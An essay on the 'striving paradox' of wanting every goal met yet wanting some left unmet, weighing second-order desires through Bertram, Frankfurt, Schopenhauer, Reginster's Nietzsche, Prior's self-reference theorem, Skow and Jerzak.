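# Second-order desires for unmet goals and the striving paradox

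## What is the striving paradox, and how are second-order desires meant to resolve it?

People want to achieve their goals, such as finishing a novel, bringing up happy children or seeing their party win an election. But many people also say they would not want a life in which everything they wanted happened, because they would have nothing left to strive for. Wanting each goal to be met seems to contradict wanting some goals to go unmet. "Striving paradox" is only a convenient label for this apparent contradiction.

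In *Wanting not to get what you want*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2008) writes that he always wants his football team to win. If it won all the time, though, he would get bored and lose interest in football, so his happiness as a fan depends on the team winning but not too often. He guesses that the same is true of career, parenting, politics and perhaps nearly everything else people do.

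People sometimes want things they would be better off without. Bertram's example is someone who wants to drink a clear liquid that turns out to be sulphuric acid. He excludes such cases by stipulating that he is rational and fully informed, and that a guardian angel or some other process has filtered his desires. The wants that survive are his wants "on the best account of wanting", and he still thinks it good for him not to get many of them. Without this stipulation, the puzzle would have an easy answer, which is that one of the two wants is a mistake and he should drop it.

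Bertram also considers a repair, on which it might be good for him to have his desires satisfied with a certain probability. He isn't sure about this, since the probability of winning would itself have to be uncertain for him to get the satisfaction he is after. Another problem is that on the day of the match, the fan wants a win rather than a 60% chance of one.

### What it is for a desire to be met

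The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that, according to most theories, a desire is always for some conceivable state of affairs. If Nora wants tea, there is a fact about which state of affairs would satisfy her, such as drinking a cup soon or merely owning one someday. Some philosophers think that people and animals can simply desire objects, so that Nora could want tea itself rather than to drink it. The majority view suits the paradox better because states of affairs, unlike objects, can exclude one another. In what follows, a goal is a desire that the person pursues.

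A desire that p is met if p is the case and unmet if it is not. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends this as the standard view and distinguishes a desire being met from the feeling of satisfaction a person may have afterwards. Either can occur without the other. If someone wants her favourite team to win the World Cup and it does, her desire is met even if she never hears the result. If a blindfolded man wants chocolate cake and eats something else that tastes and smells like it, he feels satisfied but his desire is unmet.

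Bertram's wording doesn't separate having a desire met from feeling satisfied. He worries that his satisfied desires would not give him the satisfaction they do unless many similar ones were thwarted. Separating the two removes some of the apparent contradiction, because he wants some desires to go unmet so that he can enjoy having others met. The problem remains, though, because he still wants his team to win every match and also wants it not to win some match, whatever he feels about either. Boredom doesn't make the wins count as failures either. Farokhi Kakesh gives the example of Derek, who wants to swim when the Moon rises, provided he still wants to by then, but has lost the desire by moonrise. On her account, his earlier desire is frustrated when he stays on the shore, though Derek himself is not. By the same reasoning, if a fan wants in August for his team to win in May, a win meets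 that desire even if he has stopped caring by then.

Someone might object that "I want my team to win" is shorthand for a more specific desire. Farokhi Kakesh discusses Jamie, who says he wants a Persian rug, gets one made for hanging on a wall, and protests because he wanted one for his living-room floor. The fan may likewise want a particular kind of win, hard-fought and in doubt until late. That would explain why a run of easy wins disappoints him. It doesn't obviously explain why he should accept any defeats, since a team could win every match narrowly. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that he hopes for a second goal when his team is one up.

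### Four claims that cannot all stand

Stated for a person with any list of goals, the paradox comes from four claims:

1. I want each of my goals met.
2. Whoever wants each of her goals met wants all of them met.
3. I want some goal of mine unmet.
4. No one can coherently want all her goals met and also want not all of them met.

Let the contents of the goals be p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Claims 1 and 2 together imply that the person wants the whole conjunction, p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ, to be true. Claim 3 implies that the person wants at least one of them to be false, which is the same as wanting the conjunction to be false. By claim 4, nobody can coherently have both wants. Strictly, the claims can all be true only if the person is incoherent, and Bertram's stipulation that he is rational rules that out.

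Each claim has some appeal on its own. Bertram calls the want in claim 1 trivial. Claim 2 applies a principle called agglomeration (whoever wants A and wants B should want A and B together). Claim 3 is what the bored fan discovers about himself, as a pessimist such as Schopenhauer would have expected. Claim 4 has to concern what a person wants on reflection and all things considered, where wanting a thing and its exact opposite looks like a fault. It can't mean that contradictory desires are psychologically impossible, because an addict can want to take a drug and also want not to take it.

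The proposed resolution keeps claims 1, 2 and 4 and rewrites claim 3. First-order desires are desires for ordinary things, such as snacks or the defeat of the New York Yankees (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples), and second-order desires are desires about one's first-order desires. In the rewritten claim, the fan wants some of his desires to go unmet, without wanting any particular match to be lost. Bertram describes this want as "a certain sort of second-order desire", but does not claim that the description solves anything.

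The rewriting changes what the want is about. A supporter of the rival team can share the wish that Bertram's side lose on Saturday, but disliking his club isn't enough to give her a wish about his desires. One content can also be true while the other is false. If the fan wanted nothing at all, the team could lose every match without leaving him an unmet desire. If he took up a new ambition, he could have an unmet desire even though the team won every match. If his desires are held fixed, however, one of his desires about the matches is unmet exactly when there is a match the team doesn't win.

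The resolution also depends on how one states the other want. Bertram writes that he wants his desires to be satisfied, which is also a desire about desires. On this reading, both wants are second-order and conflict directly. To separate them by level, one has to read claim 1 as shorthand for a list of ordinary wants, one for each match.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy and the fan

The terms "first-order" and "second-order" desire come largely from Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1971. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates a second-order desire with a student who wants to want to concentrate on her work. If she also wants the desire to concentrate to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks such volitions are essential to being a person. His unwilling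 addict has conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and not to take it, and wants the desire not to take it to be the one that moves her. His "wanton" addict has the same conflict but no preference about which desire moves her.

Frankfurt developed the hierarchy of desires to explain what freedom of the will is. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he says this freedom lies in bringing one's will into line with one's second-order volitions. The unwilling addict lacks it because her will is not the one she wants. T. M. Scanlon, rereading Frankfurt's articles together, also finds that the early ones treat a relation between the two orders of desire as a criterion of freedom, and that the later ones turn to wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. That project did not require the hierarchy to reconcile a desire for goals with a desire for unmet goals.

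The typical cases also differ in kind. The student wants to have a desire that she lacks or that is too weak, and the addict wants to be rid of one, or at least to stop acting on it. A change in their desires, or in the power those desires have over them, would solve either problem. The fan, however, has no complaint about his desire to see the team win. He wants to keep that desire, and he wants it to go unmet some of the time in order to protect it.

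Frankfurt has one example that comes close. A psychotherapist who treats addicts may want to crave the drug, yet want the craving never to lead him to take it. Oxford University Press's self-quiz on *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* asks whether, for Frankfurt, someone might want to have a desire and also want it to be unsatisfied, and the therapist example suggests the answer is yes. But the therapist doesn't otherwise want the drug, so he would be content if the craving always went unmet, whereas a fan whose team lost every week would be miserable.

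Odysseus is a similar case. According to the Stanford Humanities Center's *preferences among preferences*, he has himself bound to the mast because he wants to want to yield to the Sirens' song but does not want to yield to it. He keeps the desire and makes sure it goes unmet, so the combination is at least intelligible. If the paper *Whimsical Desires* is right that anything intelligible is a potential object of desire, nothing in particular rules out wanting one's own desire to go unmet. But Odysseus has a particular desire in mind and firmly opposes acting on it, whereas Bertram's fan wants his team to lose some match or other but doesn't want them to lose any particular one.

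The fan could want these things at least partly for their own sake, which is an intrinsic desire, or only as a means to something else, which is an instrumental one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the success of a favourite sports team among the things people plausibly desire intrinsically, but treats most second-order desires as instrumental. For example, I want not to act on my urge to yell at a drunk outside because I don't want rocks thrown at my window. Bertram's wish for defeats could also be instrumental, since he calls not winning too much a condition of the happy fan's life. But a few lines later he calls unpredictability "a crucial component of the good life", which suggests he values it as part of that life and not just as a means to it. It is unclear from the post which he means.

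### Two earlier cases

Gotthold Ephraim Lessing's *A rejoinder* (1778) was part of a dispute over the story of the resurrection. In a passage reproduced in the German course text *Lessing, Gotthold Ephraim*, he argues that a person's worth comes from sincere effort to reach the truth, and not from possessing it or supposing that one does, which makes people idle and proud. In his famous image, loosely paraphrased in CRCNA's *Lessing's Passion and Human Goodness* (a post on the Christian Reformed Church's website), God holds truth in his right hand and the search for it in his left, and Lessing chooses the left. This is not quite the fan's position, because Lessing gives up one of two goods, while Bertram would like to keep both. The image still shows what is odd about valuing the search, since a person who stopped wanting the truth would no longer be searching for it.

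Lessing's goal is also unmet in a different way from the fan's. A goal is open if it is unmet but may still be met, and failed if it will never be met. Once a match is lost, the goal of winning it has failed, while answering a question still under investigation is, as far as the investigator knows, an open goal. People who say they want something left to strive for usually mean that they want open goals, which does not by itself imply that they want failed ones.

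Sigmund Freud (1900) argued in *The Interpretation of Dreams* that every dream fulfils a wish, but one of his patients is a difficult case for anyone who thinks that people simply want their wishes granted. Freud (1920) reports in *Dream Psychology* that she had long wanted a caviar sandwich every morning but grudged the expense. Her husband would have bought the caviar at once if she had asked, but she begged him not to so that she could go on teasing him about it. Freud finds this explanation far-fetched, concludes that she is compelled to create an unfulfilled wish for herself, and asks why she should need one. In outline, she fits the paradox better than anyone else discussed here, since she keeps a desire that she could easily satisfy and makes sure that it isn't satisfied. She is much weaker evidence that a rational person might do the same, because Freud suspects a motive that she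 doesn't admit to, and Bertram's stipulation was meant to exclude such motives.

### What "consistent" could mean

Whether the resolution works depends on what one asks of a consistent pair of wants, and there are at least four candidates.

The least demanding standard is that neither want has a contradictory content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possible desire that pi be a rational number, which no world could satisfy. But "some desire of mine is unmet" is true of almost everybody almost all the time, and winning every match is possible, if unlikely. Both of the fan's wants therefore meet this standard, but they would do so even without the distinction between first- and second-order desires.

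Joint satisfiability is a stronger condition, since it requires one possible world in which all the desires are met. If the season has three matches, each either won or not won, there are eight possible seasons. Assuming the fan's desires stay fixed throughout, his three first-order desires are all met in exactly one of these seasons, and his second-order desire is met in the other seven. No season meets all four desires, though any three of them can be met together. This doesn't settle how bad the conflict is for him. People constantly have desires that they can't satisfy together, and the usual account of desire strength presupposes this, since it ranks two desires by which one a person would act on when she believes that she can't satisfy both.

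A third standard is that the person can put the possible worlds in a coherent order from better to worse. An order for the fan is easy to write down, say with two wins out of three at the top and no wins at the bottom. Decision theorists have many uses for such orderings, and can work out how strong the preferences are from a large enough set of pairwise comparisons. But it is less clear whether a ranking with two wins at the top still represents somebody who wants to win all three matches, or only somebody who wants to win two.

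A final question is whether a person can act on both the desire to reach a goal and the desire to have unmet goals. On the most widely held theory of desire, to desire that p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring p about. This causes little difficulty for the fan, because nothing he does from the stands affects the result, but for the same reason a win is his goal only in a loose sense. Bertram's parent and politician are harder cases because they have to decide how hard to try. If the wish for unmet goals is a real desire on this theory, it should dispose them to leave something undone. Freud's patient acts on her wish by telling her husband not to buy the caviar, but her appetite for caviar then has no influence on what she does. A novelist might come closer to acting on both desires by working as hard as she can on her current book while taking on more books than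 she can ever finish.

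## Does having desires at two levels cause the conflict or cure it?

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that people want to have something to want, as a novelist might want always to have another book to write, and that this is part of why nobody can be happy. Friedrich Nietzsche, who began as his follower, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar picture of desire. In *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, Reginster (2007) reads both as holding that people have a second-order desire as well as first-order desires for particular things. The distinction between these two levels is supposed to resolve the striving paradox, but it also appears in an argument for pessimism, which is a reason to doubt that it resolves the paradox by itself.

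### Schopenhauer's desire to desire

Reginster starts from the French writer Stendhal, who spent three years hoping to go to Paris to study mathematics. When he got there he was bored, and he began to ask whether there was any happiness on earth. Reginster doesn't think Stendhal had mistaken what he wanted, though that is an obvious explanation. A man who makes that mistake may work for intellectual success because he hopes, without admitting it to himself, to make an indifferent father proud, and then feel let down when he succeeds and his father takes no notice. He lacks something definite, even if he can't say what it is, whereas a bored person has every definite thing he wants. People can also correct mistakes about their desires, so a mistake gives no reason to doubt that happiness is possible at all.

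Schopenhauer's explanation begins with needs. A thirsty man values water because he is thirsty, and he loses interest in it once he has drunk enough. Schopenhauer thinks all human desires are like this, so that things are good only because people want them and never the other way round. It follows that no possession gives lasting enjoyment, but not that the man who has drunk will be bored, since he might feel nothing much. Reginster calls the step to boredom hasty and finds the missing premise in Schopenhauer's remarks on boredom, which describe it as an "empty longing" for a new desire. When bored people complain that they have nothing to do, they mean that nothing attracts them, not that they have no duties, which would be leisure. They mind this because they want to have some new desire, whatever it is for.

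With that premise added, the argument is short:

1. People want particular things, such as fame, love and food, and suffer for as long as they lack them.
2. People also want to have some such desire.
3. Once a person gets what she wants, she stops wanting it.
4. So a person who got everything she wanted would have no first-order desires left, and her desire to have one would be unmet.

If some of her first-order desires are unmet, she suffers, and if none are unmet, she is bored. This is why Schopenhauer says that life "swings like a pendulum to and fro between pain and boredom". No outcome meets all of her desires, just as no set of results in the three-match season meets all of the fan's.

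Reginster writes that the structure of first- and second-order desires shows why complete satisfaction is impossible, but that conclusion also depends heavily on step 3. If people could go on wanting things they already had, as a happily married man may still want to be married to his wife, all their first-order desires could be met while they still had them. Their desire to have desires would then be met as well. Schopenhauer more or less accepts this. As Reginster explains, he thinks that intrinsically good objects, if there were any, would go on arousing desire after one possessed them and so could bring fulfilment. His pessimism therefore depends on the claim that human beings never go on wanting what they have, which Reginster finds questionable. One of Schopenhauer's arguments for the claim is that every pleasure consists in the removal of some lack, but some pleasures seem to arrive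 without any earlier desire for them.

A desire to desire also differs from a desire for unmet desires, unless desires end when they are met. That exception fits Bertram's fan fairly well, since he expects that constant winning would make him lose interest in football. But if he could keep caring through an unbroken run of wins, a desire to desire would give him no reason to welcome a defeat.

### The bored prisoner

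Reginster then argues that Schopenhauer has misdescribed what bored people want. Schopenhauer mentions the convicts of Philadelphia's penitentiary, where loneliness and idleness caused such terrible boredom that some killed themselves. The convicts strongly wanted to get out but could do nothing about it. If boredom were the frustration of a desire to desire, they could not have been bored. Reginster concludes that people want to have desires because desires give them something to do.

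Having something to do isn't enough either, since easy tasks bore people too. Schopenhauer partly noticed this when he blamed boredom on "too easy a satisfaction". Reginster therefore describes boredom as the frustration of a desire for challenging activity. On this view, people can be bored even by things that are good in themselves. A scientist might think her discovery valuable whether or not anyone had wanted it, and still tire of it because she has nothing left to do. The argument no longer depends on Schopenhauer's claim about intrinsic goods, and the happily married man is no longer a counterexample. He may still want what he has and be bored if satisfying that desire never requires anything difficult of him.

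The prisoner is also a problem for the proposed resolution of the striving paradox. A prison sentence would give people the unmet desires they are supposed to want and, if the sentence has an end, the open goal of release. Yet nobody who asks for something left to strive for is asking to be imprisoned. A fan whose team never wins has plenty of unmet desires too. People also seem to want to be able to do something about their goals, with some prospect of success, and "I want some of my desires to be unmet" leaves this out.

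### Nietzsche's desire for resistance

Reginster identifies the desire for challenging activity with what Nietzsche called the will to power, which he takes to be a desire for the activity of overcoming resistance. Although the phrase and some of Nietzsche's other language suggest a desire to dominate, Nietzsche also writes of a thirst for enemies and resistance, and someone who only wanted control would be glad to meet neither. The desire can't be for resistance alone, because Nietzsche associates power with growth, and a person who was blocked by obstacles forever would not grow. It can't be for the state of having won either, since Nietzsche contrasts power with the happiness of having all one's desires satisfied.

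This desire has no definite object until the person wants something else. A hard puzzle resists only someone who wants to solve it, and a strong opponent resists only someone who wants to beat him. For this reason Reginster calls the will to power a second-order desire: it is a desire to overcome resistance in the pursuit of some first-order desire. A person satisfies it only if three conditions hold:

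- she desires some definite end;
- something resists her achieving it;
- she actually succeeds in overcoming the resistance.

Success removes the resistance, which is one of the conditions for satisfying the will to power. Reginster concludes that its satisfaction necessarily brings about its dissatisfaction, and he calls this the paradox of the will to power.

Nietzsche liked to illustrate the pursuit of power with the Greek *agon*, or contest. The competitors want to play, which involves caring about winning. If they lose, they have failed to overcome the resistance, and their will to power is frustrated. If they win, the game is over and they can no longer play, even though playing is what they wanted. They can't recover the activity by repeating the same victory, just as a mathematician can't by solving the same problem again. They need new challenges, and perhaps greater ones.

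Reginster denies that this makes the will to power self-defeating. People satisfy it whenever they succeed at something difficult. But it can't bring them fulfilment, which he defines as complete satisfaction with nothing left to desire.

He seems right about this, but only if the three conditions don't all have to hold at a single moment. During the game, the competitor hasn't yet succeeded, and once she has, nothing resists her. If the conditions had to hold simultaneously, nobody could ever satisfy the will to power, and it would be self-defeating after all. Reginster also writes that the ongoing activity satisfies it. The simplest way to reconcile these remarks is to apply the conditions to a whole stretch of activity, such as a match from start to finish or three years' work on a proof. The competitor who wins has then had exactly what she wanted. Her wanting another match on Monday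 is hardly more paradoxical than wanting dinner after lunch, although lunch takes away one's appetite for a few hours and victory apparently doesn't. "Necessarily" is also too strong, because someone who finishes one difficult project may be in the middle of another.

### Wanting an end and wanting opposition to it

A footnote in Reginster's paper raises a harder problem. In a passage about the will in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche writes of being both an end and an opposition to ends. His German word for opposition is *Widerspruch*, which usually means contradiction, rather than *Widerstand*, his word for resistance. Reginster explains this choice by observing that "one cannot coherently endorse an end and will opposition to its realization". But someone who wills power apparently does both, since she endorses winning and also wants opponents strong enough to put her victory in doubt.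 Reginster says only that the desire for strong opponents "may seem to contradict" the desire to win.

Putting the two desires at different levels does not seem to help, because the principle in the footnote does not refer to levels. The same person endorses winning and wants opposition to it. If the principle is true, she is incoherent, and calling one of her desires second-order does not change that.

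A better reply is that the principle is false, or holds only for opposition that succeeds. A chess player can want to win, want a strong opponent, and get both. Success is one of the three conditions for satisfying the will to power, so whenever she satisfies hers in a game, she also satisfies her desire to win it. She can satisfy both desires, whereas Bertram's fan can't satisfy both of his. But this reply relies on the difference between resistance and failure, not on a difference in levels. "I want to win" and "I want to win a hard game" are compatible for the same reason, even though both are about the game.

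The two levels do explain how the desire for resistance depends on the desire for an end. If the chess player stopped wanting to win, her opponent would no longer be resisting her, however well he played. The levels also explain why almost any end will do. But a real conflict can remain. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a conjecture is true and also wants to overcome the difficulty of finding out, and a colleague offers to tell her the answer. She can't have both the answer today and the struggle, and she can't decide between them just from the fact that one of her desires is about the other.

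Nietzsche's desire also differs from Bertram's. A player who beat a series of ever stronger opponents would satisfy her will to power every time without failing at any goal, whereas Bertram thinks his team should sometimes lose. Reginster comes closer to Bertram's view in his 2006 book, *The Affirmation of Life*. Niina, in *A Critical Review of Bernard Reginster's Nietzsche-Interpretation*, quotes a passage in which Reginster argues that creative people keep looking for greater tasks and, because their strength is limited, will eventually meet one that defeats them. They accept this failure but don't seek it. A Nietzschean could therefore drop the claim that people want some of their goals unmet, and say only that they want a life of difficult undertakings in which some goals will predictably fail. Perhaps that is all many people mean, though Bertram seems to mean more.

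### One desire, two desires or none

Several readers of Nietzsche doubt that the will to power has the structure Reginster gives it. Miyasaki (2013), in *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology*, argues that Reginster faces a dilemma. If people want resistance only as a means to having overcome it, they have no reason to look for more once they have won. If they want it as more than a means, they want both to preserve it and to overcome it, which is contradictory. Miyasaki concludes that Reginster has described two basic desires, one for resistance and one for overcoming it.

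The dilemma leaves out things that people want as parts of an activity. Someone who wants to eat an apple needs an apple to start with and has none when she finishes, but she doesn't want the apple both preserved and gone. Miyasaki would be right about a player who wanted to win this game and also wanted it never to end, but a player who would be content with another game doesn't have that conflict.

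Miyasaki proposes that the will to power is a general feature of action, namely that every action meets some resistance, rather than a desire or a goal. Krch (2014), in *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence*, agrees with Reginster that power is the activity of overcoming resistance, but finds Reginster's evidence, mostly from unpublished notes, inconclusive. Krch also takes the will to power to be a tendency that each of a person's drives has independently, rather than a desire. If either is right, Nietzsche did not have a second-order desire in mind here. That would be a serious objection to Reginster's interpretation of Nietzsche, but people could still have the desire Reginster describes, and the example of the bored prisoner gives some reason to think they do.

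The *Journal of Nietzsche Studies* published a symposium on Reginster's book in 2012. Maudemarie Clark's contribution is mostly about nihilism and suffering, and *Metaethics and Nihilism in Reginster's The Affirmation of Life* (Hussain, 2012) is about the status of values. Ivan Soll's criticism is directly about what the desire is for. According to Niina, Soll holds that power is a capacity, not an activity, and that overcoming resistance is only a necessary condition of experiencing one's power. If he is right that power is a capacity, the paradox of the will to power disappears. For example, winning ends a chess player's game but leaves her ability to win intact, and probably improves it.

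Reginster defended his view in the same issue. Niina finds the defence weak on the point about experiencing power but sides with Reginster on the larger question. He argues that people experience their power only in using it, so even a desire for that experience is a desire for the activity. That seems right about the experience, and it is enough to bring the paradox back, since the activity stops when the player wins. Someone who wanted only to be able to win, and didn't care about exercising the ability, would escape the paradox, but she would also have no reason to want anything left to strive for.

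Niina's own complaint is that Reginster keeps too much of Schopenhauer. On Reginster's account, people must lack something and want it before they can want resistance to getting it. Niina thinks Nietzsche reversed the order: people begin with an abundance of strength that they enjoy using, and they seek resistance so that they can keep using it. He may well be right about Nietzsche, who asks in a notebook entry of 1883 what people act from and treats what they act towards as secondary. But a wrestler full of energy still meets no resistance until he tries to do something, such as throw his opponent. Reversing the order changes where the striving starts, but the wrestler still needs both a goal and a desire for resistance to it.

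### Does a good life require fulfilment?

Schopenhauer and Reginster's Nietzsche both think that people never reach a state in which they have nothing left to desire. Schopenhauer blames the lack of intrinsically good things, while Nietzsche blames the nature of desire, so that even a world full of good things would not help. They disagree about whether this is bad. Schopenhauer assumes that true happiness would be fulfilment, and concludes that it doesn't exist. Nietzsche's "new happiness" is the successful pursuit of difficult things, and a person who had it would always have something left to want.

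As a way out, Schopenhauer recommends giving up all desires through ascetic practice. This fits poorly with his assumption about happiness. A person with no desires has no unmet ones, yet he allows us to call her condition the highest good only "metaphorically and figuratively". He evidently thinks that true happiness involves having desires as well as having none unmet. That position is consistent, but it needs an argument. If having desires matters for happiness, it isn't clear why a person must meet all of them at once to be happy.

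Nietzsche's verdict needs an argument too. In the 2006 book, Reginster suggests that power would be a good if people desire it and if nothing can be valuable for a person unless she can desire it. Hussain objects that this treats a necessary condition of being valuable as a sufficient one. The objection applies to the second-order desire in particular, because people can want to overcome resistance without a life spent overcoming it being good. In the 2007 paper, Reginster relies more on the common judgement that an achievement's difficulty adds to its value, though he grants that this would require careful analysis. He also cites Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's research on happiness as empirical support. Schopenhauer could accept that people feel best when absorbed in something hard, but reply that this only makes them less miserable than usual.

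If a good life requires fulfilment, the fan will never have one, and sorting his desires into two levels only helps to explain why. If it doesn't, he can live well without getting everything he wants, and that would be true even if all his desires were first-order.

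## Can the wish for an unmet desire apply to itself?

The distinction between levels has done little so far to remove conflicts between desires, but it helps with the question of whether a desire can apply to itself. Bertram's wish that some of his desires go unmet is itself one of his desires. If it counts as one of the desires that might go unmet, it can produce a contradiction on its own, whatever he wants for his football team.

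Suppose Clara wants only two things, for a publisher to accept her novel and for her son to pass an exam, apart from one further desire, D, that at least one of her desires be unmet. If every publisher rejects the novel, D is met and there is no difficulty. But suppose a publisher accepts it and her son passes, so that only D could be unmet. If D is unmet, one of her desires is unmet, which is all D requires, so D is met. If D is met, all three of her desires are met, so D is unmet.

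D, the wish for an unmet desire, becomes paradoxical when a person has everything else they wanted. Few people will ever be in this position, but it is the one people imagine when they want something left to strive for.

### Prior's theorem

It seems to follow that Clara can't have got everything else she wanted. The argument uses only the definition of D and ordinary logic:

1. Suppose that Clara has D and that D is unmet.
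2. If D is unmet, all of her desires are met.
3. D is one of her desires, so D is met, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So if Clara has D, D is met, and at least one of her desires is unmet.
5. Since D is met, the unmet desire must be some other one.

This is a strange thing to be able to prove. Suppose a publisher has accepted the novel, and the exam result is in a sealed envelope on Clara's kitchen table. She notices that she has D, goes through the five steps and concludes that her son has failed, even though nobody can learn an exam result by thinking about their own wishes.

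The logician Arthur Prior published the general result in "On a Family of Paradoxes" (1961), which Bartlett (1992) reprints in *Reflexivity*. His first example is Epimenides, a Cretan who says that nothing Cretans say is true. If that were true it would be false, so it is false, and some Cretan has said something true. This can't be Epimenides' own statement, so Cretans must have made at least two statements. Clara's case matches a variation that Prior credits to the philosopher Peter Geach, in which a Cretan says only that not everything Cretans say is true. If a Cretan says this, it is true, and some other Cretan statement must be false. The proofs don't depend on anything specific to saying, and Prior points out that they work equally well for believing, hoping and fearing.

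Prior accepts the result and infers that if Clara's other desires are all met, she doesn't have D, however much she seems to. He came to this view reluctantly. In one of his examples, Mr. X goes into Room 7 by mistake, believing that he is in Room 8 and that a colleague he considers an idiot is in Room 7. At six o'clock he thinks that nothing anyone is thinking in Room 7 is true. If he is alone there and has no other thoughts, the theorem implies that he can't be thinking this, although he could have thought it in Room 8. Prior concludes that facts people don't know about must sometimes leave their attitudes "oddly blocked". Likewise, whether Clara has D would depend on what is in the envelope.

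Later philosophers have also found this hard to accept. Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016), in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox*, point out that the theorem also applies to how things seem. Suppose Clara seems to wish that something she seems to want is unmet. By the same five steps, something else she seems to want is unmet. So if everything else she seems to want has happened, Prior would have to deny that she even seems to have this wish. Williamson, in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, writes that on some readings the theorem "just looks to be false". At 8.45 one morning he wrote only that whatever he visibly wrote at 8.45 was not so, but the theorem implies that he wrote two things.

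Bacon and colleagues consider giving up step 3, which applies a claim about all of Clara's desires to D in particular. This move isn't always valid in a free logic. Someone can say that Pegasus flies although there is no such thing as Pegasus, and Clara could perhaps want one of her desires to be unmet although there is no such proposition for general claims to cover. But general claims would then be much less useful. "Whatever anyone knows is true" would imply nothing about a particular proposition until someone had shown that there is such a proposition. Williamson adds that scientists who state their theories in this general form would need the same extra assumption whenever they applied them, even in physics. Bacon and colleagues are ultimately inclined to accept Prior's results.

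### Taking the wish off its own list

Clara can say what she wants without settling any of this. Let D₁ be the desire that at least one of her first-order desires is unmet. Because D₁ is about her own desires, it isn't first-order, so it isn't one of the desires it is about. If the publisher accepts the novel and her son passes the exam, D₁ is simply unmet; otherwise it is met. The proof now fails at step 3, because D₁ isn't among the desires that must all be met.

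D₁ is also closer to what people have in mind. By step 4, D is met whenever anyone has it, so it could never disappoint anyone. But someone who has achieved everything and has nothing left to strive for is disappointed. D₁ fits her case because it is unmet exactly when all her goals are met.

The want on the other side of the paradox needs similar treatment. Suppose Clara wants all of her desires to be met, including this one, and that both of her goals are met. Whether this desire is met then depends only on whether it is itself met. Prior describes the same impasse for a Cretan who says that everything Cretans say is true, when all the other Cretan statements are true. He thinks nobody can say this in those circumstances, but admits that his theorems don't prove it. Clara avoids the impasse if, as before, "I want my goals met" stands for a list of ordinary wants. She still can't have D₁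 met along with both of her goals, but each of these desires is now definitely met or unmet in every outcome.

### Desires that feed back on themselves

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, discusses a similar problem about welfare. He defends preferentism, the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they want. On this view, someone's welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of his satisfied intrinsic desires minus the total intensity of his frustrated ones. Suppose a man wants beer, peanuts and warm weather, and mostly doesn't get them, so that these first-order desires contribute −6 to his welfare. He also wants, with intensity 10, to be badly off, meaning to have a welfare below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6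 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

A preferentist could reply that nobody can have this combination of desires. Perhaps the man really wants none of his first-order desires to be satisfied, which is harmless for the same reason as D₁. Skow takes the reply seriously but finds it strained when he imagines a man in a bar, full of self-loathing, who understands what welfare is and wants his own to be negative. The reply also implies odd changes of mind. Suppose someone's only desires are for peanuts, with intensity 20, and to be badly off, with intensity 10. While he is eating peanuts, his welfare is 10 and there is no contradiction. But his desire for peanuts weakens as he eats. Once its intensity drops below 10, the reply implies that he has to stop wanting to be badly off, although all he notices is that he is less keen on peanuts.

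Skow's own solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. In the simplest version, welfare W runs from −M to M, and the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/M. The man's welfare then has to solve the equation

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M),

which gives W = −6M/(M + 10). If M is 20, for example, his welfare is −4 and his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.2. Skow doesn't need the relation to be a straight line. As long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously with welfare, there is some level at which the two sides balance.

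Degrees of satisfaction might give D a status too. On Skow's view, if a man's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, it is satisfied to degree zero, and D could perhaps be satisfied to degree zero when Clara has everything else she wants. But this means giving up the rule that a desire that p is met if and only if p is the case. Skow accepts this, and suspects that a runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours partly gets what he wants if he finishes in 3:01. He also has to deny that anyone can want to be badly off with a sharp cut-off at zero. Clara's wish for at least one unmet desire seems to have just such a cut-off, since a single unmet desire is enough to meet it, so Skow's view may allow her a desire similar to D but not D itself.

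A desire can also refer to itself indirectly, through another person's desire. In *Paradoxical Desires*, Jerzak (2018) imagines two acquaintances, Mal and Ben. Mal's strongest desire is that Ben not get what he most wants, and Ben's strongest desire is that Mal get what she most wants. So Ben gets his wish if and only if Mal gets hers, and Mal gets hers if and only if Ben doesn't get his. Ben therefore gets his wish if and only if he doesn't. Neither person has a desire about their own desires, and neither desire would create a paradox if the other person most wanted a beer.

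Jerzak considers three ways out. One is to deny that Mal and Ben could have these desires. But people often have desires about other people's desires, and Mal's behaviour might be hard to explain otherwise. If she knocks away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications, it isn't enough to say that she doesn't want him to have ice cream. Perhaps either of them could have the desire, but not both at once. But suppose Ben first hopes that a friend gets a job, then forgets about her and begins to wish Mal well. Either Mal loses her desire on the spot, although nothing about her has changed, or her desire stops Ben from forming his. Many philosophers, including Jerzak, accept that what someone is thinking can depend on her surroundings. For example, people who have never encountered a substance may be unable to think about it. But Mal and Ben know each other and understand what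 desires are, so he sees no similar explanation for why either would be unable to form the desire.

Another way out is to deny that someone's strongest desire is satisfied if and only if what she most wants is the case. If John wants a beer and gets a poisoned one, one might say that he drank a beer without getting what he wanted. Jerzak replies that John evidently most wanted a beer without poison in it. He also thinks the paradox would return in terms of desires that only seem to be satisfied.

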